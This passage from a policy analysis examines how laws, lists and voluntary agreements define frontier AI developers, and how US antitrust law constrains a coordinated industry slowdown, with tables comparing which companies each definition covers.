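Under the EU AI Act, a model enters the top tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP or if the European Commission designates it. Either criterion is enough, whereas the American states require all of theirs to be met. The Act has no revenue condition.

An annex to the Act lists what the Commission considers before it designates a model:

- the number of parameters
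- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability
- reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The Commission weighs reach together with the other evidence, so passing 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the top tier. Counting businesses separately from individuals also gives weight to developers like Anthropic that sell mainly to companies.

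Maldonado explains that a company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can also try to avoid being covered by the rule by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

This is the only rule so far that could produce the right group for the invented six-month stop. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm are above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could designate Fir, and Dogwood could ask for an exemption because its models are weak. But the result depends on officials recognising how capable Fir is before it catches up.

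California has a slower way to correct its definitions. By January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, but it cannot change them itself. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left that problem to later laws.

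### Federal drafts

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would create a federal definition of a frontier model. Maldonado reports that this definition matches California's. The Act would therefore make the definition more consistent across the country but do little to change which companies qualify.

Maldonado would prefer Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would follow risk more closely than one based on compute. However, if discovering a dangerous capability gives a company new duties, the company has a reason not to look for one.

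In a separate federal effort, President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The deadline was 28 November. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public, so the government may have a draft it has not released.

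Even a published proposal might not be relevant to frontier developers, because it could rename all AI instead of defining a narrower group of very capable systems. For now, the order gives the new phrase the same meaning as the existing legal term "artificial intelligence", which covers far more than the most advanced models. The science adviser has to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one, and only Congress can put it into law.

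### Looking at the company's spending

A law's coverage can also depend on the company rather than on individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, suggest covering companies that spend heavily on AI research and development. Their sample text applies to a company that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They also consider counting only spending on compute, letting either kind of spending qualify a company, and requiring both high spending and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

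One of their reasons is that models change faster than companies do. In September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, OpenAI released o1-mini. This small reasoning model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but had almost certainly used too little compute to meet that threshold. OpenAI would still have been an obvious company to cover.

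Measuring a model's compute also raises questions that regulators would not have to settle to know whom a company-level spending test covers. A training run may fail halfway and restart from an earlier point, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the wasted operations count. A developer may use a large model to find a better design for a small one, which then needs little training of its own. If models keep learning while people use them, training may have no clear end.

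Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from the company as a whole. A thief could steal a research secret, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or several small models could be dangerous when they work together. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when its manufacturer changes its operations.

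This is a good argument for shared safety practices, which often concern how a company operates. It is also relevant to collective restraint, because if members promised only to limit their largest training run, a company could keep improving small models and designing better ones. A limit on research spending would restrict that work, but would probably be much harder to negotiate.

### Problems with a spending test

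The obvious difficulty is that a company could divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be easy to spot because, by their estimate, only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

A harder problem is dividing up a single company's spending, because the same chips can train models and serve customers. Suppose a developer spends $1.8 billion on compute and nothing else. If 60% of that is for research, its research spending is $1.08 billion and it is covered, but if it reports 50%, the figure falls to $900 million and it is not. Regulators can demand records to check the split, but the members of a voluntary agreement can't demand them from outsiders.

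Costs are even harder to assign in a conglomerate. A cloud company's engineers and data centres may support its own models, its customers' models and a shopping website, so their costs have to be divided among the three. The state test avoids this by counting all revenue, but a retailer like Dogwood then qualifies as a large developer mainly because of its grocery sales. A spending test would count only AI research, provided that the accounts could separate it from the rest of the business.

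Dogwood might still qualify, because a company can spend $1 billion on AI research and produce weak models. It would then be an extra party to persuade in a restraint agreement, with little to hold back. But a company with weak models may catch up. Amazon was 33 months behind the leader in August 2026, based on an old model, and less than six months behind in December, on a different index. A spending test might have identified Amazon as a likely contender earlier than a test of its released models did.

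The opposite mistake is more serious for restraint. A spending test would miss a company that approached the frontier cheaply by learning from others. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Open-weight models lag the frontier by only a few months, so this spread may already be a practical concern.

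### What start-up investors prefer

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) favours revenue tests. It has a financial interest because it invests in AI start-ups that would have to follow these rules. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, investing partner Guido Appenzeller calls a fixed compute threshold "a time bomb" because chips keep getting faster.

Appenzeller also objects to tests based on training costs. A start-up often builds on an open-weight model without knowing what the original developer spent, so it cannot calculate the total cost. Some start-ups have seven employees, none of them a lawyer, yet spend a large part of their investors' money on compute. A revenue test would exempt them until they had a successful product and could afford to comply.

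This makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork. But a16z also wants more companies to compete at the frontier, which would make collective restraint harder. A revenue test would exempt Cedar, the well-funded start-up only three months behind the leader, just when it might catch up. Even $500 million is too low a threshold for a16z in some cases. It mentions a company with few employees that reached that annual rate of revenue in about 15 months and would face the same duties as Google.

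### Which of the twenty developers qualify

The table applies the state two-part test to the twenty developers. Like the laws, it uses the revenue of the whole corporate group, so more companies pass than if it counted only AI revenue.

| Developer | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Group revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Probably | Yes | Probably |
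| Meta | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Unknown | Yes | Cannot be verified |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei | Unknown | Yes | Cannot be verified |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral and Cohere | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be verified |

Four developers probably qualify, and Meta may be a fifth. CSIS lists only xAI and OpenAI, because Epoch AI's data from May 2026 showed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ FLOP. An earlier Epoch estimate had put GPT-4.5 below that threshold. Companies know their own compute and may have to comply even if no public estimate lists them. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register in New York.

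The revenue test currently makes no difference to the probable list. Fourteen of the twenty developers pass it, including all five that are likely to have enough compute. The test would matter if one of the six companies in the last row trained a much larger model. They include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which were all within a year of the leader in August.

Some of the gaps may close in January. New York's list will show which companies have registered, and a large developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any others. Registration would be better evidence than an outside estimate. Absence from the list would prove less, since the company might have too little revenue, keep its frontier models out of New York, or have failed to register.

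### Using the state test for an agreement

The state test is a reasonable starting point for shared safety practices. It includes most of the leading American developers, and they will already have to write safety frameworks and report incidents in at least one state. An agreement could build on these requirements by adding common tests or audits. The affiliate rule would also prevent a member from moving its AI work to a sister company that had not signed.

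The compute definition would help with restraint as well, because it covers a developer as soon as training begins.

The list of companies is much less suitable. In August, all five likely members together could have stopped for no longer than just OpenAI and Anthropic could have, because Moonshot was only about 4.4 months behind. Moonshot might eventually pass the compute test, but with less than $500 million in revenue, it would still be in only the lower tier.

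A voluntary agreement could join two criteria with "or", as the European rules do. It would cover every company that meets the state test and any other developer whose best public model is within twelve months of the leader. On the August scores, the second criterion would add Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and the start-up Thinking Machines, for a total of ten developers. If all ten joined, they could stop for 12.6 months before MiniMax caught up.

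The Commission can impose duties on a company it designates, but members of a voluntary agreement can only invite a company to join. Moonshot could decline and sell its next model to customers who did not want to keep waiting.

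## Lists drawn in practice and the limits set by competition law

Governments, companies and litigants have drawn up at least seven lists of AI developers since 2023. Few use a measurable cut-off, so readers have to infer the criterion from which companies are included and which are left out. An agreement among the listed companies must also comply with competition law, which restricts joint slowdowns much more than joint safety tests.

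### Four lists from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. The founders required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's projects.

The Forum's founders defined frontier models as those exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition would admit only a company whose model had just surpassed all others. The Forum evidently applied it loosely in admitting Amazon, whose best model at the end of 2024 was about 16 months behind the leader on Epoch's index. The other two conditions depend on a company's attitude to safety, so a developer with strong models and no interest in safety would fail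 them, even though its participation in a restraint agreement would matter more than Amazon's.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later, including Nvidia and MiniMax. The signatories include twelve of the twenty developers: all eight American ones, Mistral, Cohere, Zhipu and MiniMax. The other eight, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are all Chinese. Samsung, IBM and the South Korean internet company Naver signed even though they are not among the twenty, so the main criterion seems to have been willingness to sign.

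The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. In extreme cases, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. But each company sets its own threshold and would stop on its own, so it would have no protection from rivals that continue.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made their own safety commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The companies included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The commitments covered testing, data security and transparency, and did not require any company to slow down.

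The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In August 2025 the list of signatories had 26 companies, including many small European firms and seven of the twenty developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A missing signature matters less here than on a purely voluntary list, because companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

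### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during both training and deployment, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

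Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and two executives of the software company Palantir among those who attended the accord's signing but did not sign it.

The accord addresses companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Five of the signatories clearly fit that description, but Nvidia's best model was almost 17 months behind the leader in August. AMD also sells AI chips and is not on the list, so Nvidia's importance as a chip supplier may not explain its inclusion. Perhaps the only criteria were being prominent, American and willing to sign.

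Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them, according to CNA:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a process for introducing controls on its models.
- **By 31 January 2027:** minimum standards for these controls are in place, and a committee of each company's board aims to have met to review compliance.

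If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor has one month to investigate before the board committee meets. That is enough time to find out whether controls exist, but probably not whether they work. None of the dates limits training or release.

Microsoft is absent, so one more large company has not promised to let auditors in. Its absence would matter less to a pause, because Moonshot would still be the first outsider to catch up.

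### One lawsuit against slowing down and one against continuing

The four subscribers who sued in September live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

The plaintiffs' list of defendants follows from what the companies' leaders did on one day, not from the quality of their models. Meta could have had the best model and still been left off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

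*Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies taking a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. The plaintiffs support a company's independent decision to slow down AI for safety, and they are not challenging the companies' requests for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

The companies are likely to dispute that they agreed. They could describe an essay and three replies as opinions about what the industry should do, with no commitment to do it. The plaintiffs also point to the July statement, in which senior staff at leading AI companies urged the government to back an international slowdown of automated AI development. The companies could answer that this was a request to the government and not a deal between rivals.

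The proposed class suggests a market for paid chatbot subscriptions because it excludes users of the free versions. Other plaintiffs have defined similar markets. *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), an earlier class action over Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, concerns consumer generative AI. Two months before that complaint, Musk's companies relied on a chatbot market when they sued Apple and OpenAI, as JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reported. This may now be awkward for SpaceXAI, a defendant alongside OpenAI in a case where a narrow chatbot market would help the plaintiffs.

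SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants, but the judge refused in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling keeps the four companies in one case but does not decide whether they broke the law.

In the November lawsuit, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, seek the opposite result. They want a judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, including computers. They base the case on California's unfair competition law, which covers many kinds of unlawful business conduct.

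Four companies therefore face one claim that they agreed to slow down and another that they have not stopped. Both sets of plaintiffs can be right, because the subscribers object to a private agreement while the nonprofits want a public order. A court order would also remove much of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a judge have not made a deal with each other, but the problem of outsiders would remain.

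### The lists compared

| List | Size | Apparent criterion | Notable absentees | Practices or restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, May 2024 | 6 | Trains advanced models and supports joint safety work | xAI and all Chinese developers | Practices |
| Seoul commitments, with later signatories | 20 | Develops AI and is willing to sign | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | Practices, with restraint by each company alone in extreme cases |
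| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Chinese AI company | All American developers | Practices |
| EU code of practice, August 2025 | 26, plus xAI in part | Provides a general-purpose model and is willing to sign | Meta and all Chinese developers | Practices |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Prominent American company willing to sign | Microsoft and Amazon | Practices |
| Subscribers' lawsuit, September 2026 | 4 | Its leader publicly supported a slower pace | Meta | Restraint, as alleged |
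| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | 5 | Leading American developer | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers | None promised, but the plaintiffs want a court to impose a halt |

Every list except the Chinese commitments includes Anthropic and OpenAI but leaves out Moonshot. Based on the August scores, each of those six groups could have stopped for 4.4 months, whether it had four members or 26.

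The companies have also promised different things in different places. They sign joint documents about practices, but the only joint restraint on the list is one alleged in a lawsuit. Commercial interest is an obvious reason, and competition law is another.

### How American law treats a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. Some agreements, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without studying their effects.

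Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the agreement had no purpose beyond restricting development, a safety motive probably would not make it lawful. A court would take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research jointly that let each company choose its own timetable.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that say competition makes them release models too early would be making a similar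 argument.

The engineers wanted to stop clients from comparing prices, whereas AI developers might agree on a specific test for a specific danger and still compete on everything else. The more precisely an agreement identifies the danger, the easier it should be to present as a product standard. For example, "No model that can break into hospital networks unaided goes on sale without this safeguard" is easier to defend than an agreement that everyone will work at half speed.

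Government encouragement would not necessarily protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their buying programme and gone along with it. The Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The regular meetings under the White House accord may be harmless, but a presidential signature would not make a pacing agreement reached there lawful.

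The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research ventures some protection from antitrust liability. Courts judge these ventures by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government limit the damages they could owe. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for pacing agreements.

### The trouble with covering the whole market

A narrow market with few firms makes restraint easier to organise, but it also makes those firms look more powerful to a court. Suppose Americans spend $10 billion a year on chatbot subscriptions, and $9.5 billion of it goes to four companies that have agreed to slow down. If the market is limited to chatbot subscriptions, the four have a 95% share. If customers would also accept $10 billion worth of AI features in search engines, office software and other companies' products as substitutes, the market is $20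 billion and the four have a 47.5% share.

Under the rule of reason, the members would want the broader market. Their lawyers might argue that any customer who disliked the slowdown could easily move to DeepSeek or Moonshot. But if those companies had equally good models, the slowdown would not hold back AI development, so a stronger defence would mean a smaller public benefit from the agreement.

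The two problems do not always move together, because customers can accept a product as a substitute even if its developer is not near the frontier. Most subscribers might be satisfied with an older model from a company that is three years behind. Many such companies would limit the members' power over prices, but none could build the withheld model during a twelve-month pause. This is the best case for the members. In the worst case, customers refuse to use Chinese models while Chinese developers catch up, so the members have both market power and an ineffective agreement.

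Adding members makes the legal problem worse, because each developer that joins to make the pause last longer leaves dissatisfied customers with one fewer alternative. An agreement that included everyone capable of building the withheld model would, by design, leave customers without a competing version.

If a court applies the per se rule, these market shares hardly matter. Two companies with 5% each can break the law by limiting output together, and the subscribers would not have to prove a precise market. A narrow market hurts the members only if the court agrees to consider their reasons, so the first dispute will probably be over which rule applies.

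### Amodei's three steps and a narrow waiver

Each of the three steps in Amodei's proposal involves a different set of participants. In the first, individual companies admit outside evaluators. This requires no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. The third extends coordination to the rest of the world, with international inspections.

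The second step might use capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before continuing. Holland & Knight reports that Amodei also suggested coordinating on training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Ten of the twenty developers are in democratic countries: the eight American ones, Mistral and Cohere. Based on the August scores, all ten together could have delayed the frontier no longer than Anthropic and OpenAI alone, because Moonshot would have caught up just as soon in either case. A longer delay would have required the third step, which is the hardest to negotiate.

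For the second step, Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver that covered only conversations would let companies discuss how quickly models were improving, but they would still need protection for any limit they agreed on afterwards.

Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. He is right that work with evaluators does not need an exemption, and the same is probably true of many shared tests. But an agreed limit on development would still pose a legal problem.

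The idea of an exemption had reached Congress before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations.

### What officials would allow already

Competition officials were mostly unimpressed. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He worried that leading companies would use the combination to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

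Others argue that the companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

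Woodward also cited a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack or ways to defend against it, without raising antitrust concerns. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output or business plans.

AI developers could use the same distinction for many safety practices. If one company finds that a model helps users make malware when they phrase a request in a certain way, it can warn the others without mentioning its next release. According to Mondaq, discussions of model capabilities, training investment and release dates come closer to breaking competition law.

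This makes a restraint agreement hard even to design. To decide who should join and how long it should last, the companies need to know how close each of them is to a dangerous capability, which is commercially sensitive information. An independent evaluator could collect it from each company and report only whether a checkpoint had been reached. The companies would learn less about each other, and a regulator would have less reason to suspect that they were using safety talks to plan their releases. An agreement to stop at the checkpoint would still need its own justification.

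The Justice Department is considering updated guidance. It can also issue a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a company's proposed arrangement. This would help with shared tests, but neither guidance nor a letter binds private plaintiffs. The subscribers could have sued even if Woodward had approved Amodei's essay in full, although a court might have found the department's reasoning persuasive. Only Congress can create a statutory exemption that also bars private claims.

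The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would still be useful. One contributor said industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that competition agencies should not be asked to weigh safety against lost competition, because they lack the expertise and because many other social aims could then justify restraints on competition too.

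The Chamber's contributors and the officials make a good case that shared practices don't need an exemption. They are less convincing if they mean that existing law is enough for every kind of safety cooperation. An agreement to hold back a model for a year is a restriction whatever its purpose, and someone who thinks such a pause is essential has good reason to ask Congress for permission. The disagreement is about whether competing companies should decide on a pause themselves.

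### Who gets shut out

Critics of an exemption worry about smaller developers. A required test that costs $5 million would take 10% of a start-up's annual revenue if it earns $50 million, but only 0.025% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion. The large companies might sincerely consider the test necessary and still benefit because it burdens smaller competitors more.

Some standards would also be impossible for open-weight developers to meet. For example, members might agree that a developer must be able to monitor every user and withdraw a model after an accident. Moonshot cannot do this once people have downloaded its weights. The rule may be justified for a dangerous model, but for a harmless one it would only protect closed developers from a cheaper competitor.

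Whether exclusion hurts a start-up depends on what the members do. If they agree to a voluntary slowdown, the start-up gains because it can keep working while its largest rivals wait. It is at greater risk if the members meet to write safety standards without it, especially if those standards later become law, as the White House accord allows. Ferguson's objection concerns this second case, in which an exemption lets members write regulation that binds the companies left out.

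A standards body open to every developer would reduce the problem, and one of the Chamber's contributors thinks such a body could work within existing law. Members could also scale audits to how dangerous a model is, so a small company with weak models would pay little. Exempting all small companies would be riskier, because a small developer can be close to the frontier.

The complaint about exclusion also comes from China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before saying who was invited. Amodei's essay mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. A longer lead would give the members more time for a pause, but pursuing it could make Chinese developers less willing to join the third step, which any pause beyond a few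 months would need.

### The definition people actually use

The five defendants in the nonprofits' lawsuit are also the five American companies in Epoch's estimates of computing fleets. Several of the definitions produce the same names once Chinese companies are removed. The table applies four definitions to the eight American developers.

| American developers that | Names | Difference from the nonprofits' list |
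|---|---|---|
| Have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, including probable and possible cases | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | None |
| Were within twelve months of the leader on Epoch's index in August 2026 | The same five | None |
| Keep their best model closed, including one probable case | The same five | None |
| Have over 100 million monthly users, including probable cases | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Adds Microsoft, omits Anthropic and SpaceXAI |

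The nonprofits may therefore have had compute, capability or closed models in mind when they drew up their list, but probably not reach. The White House list has the same five companies plus Nvidia, which none of the four definitions includes. The start-up Thinking Machines passes the twelve-month test but appears on neither list, perhaps because people choose familiar companies before checking any measurements.

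The American lists from 2026 also leave out every Chinese developer. In August, ten developers, counting Thinking Machines, were within a year of the leader. Four of them were Chinese, and none of those four appears in either lawsuit or signed the White House accord. An American court or president has an obvious reason to start with American companies, and doing so is sensible for audits. But a pause limited to the listed companies would leave out Moonshot, which was closer to the leader than four of the six companies that signed the accord and would have been the first company outside the pause to catch up.
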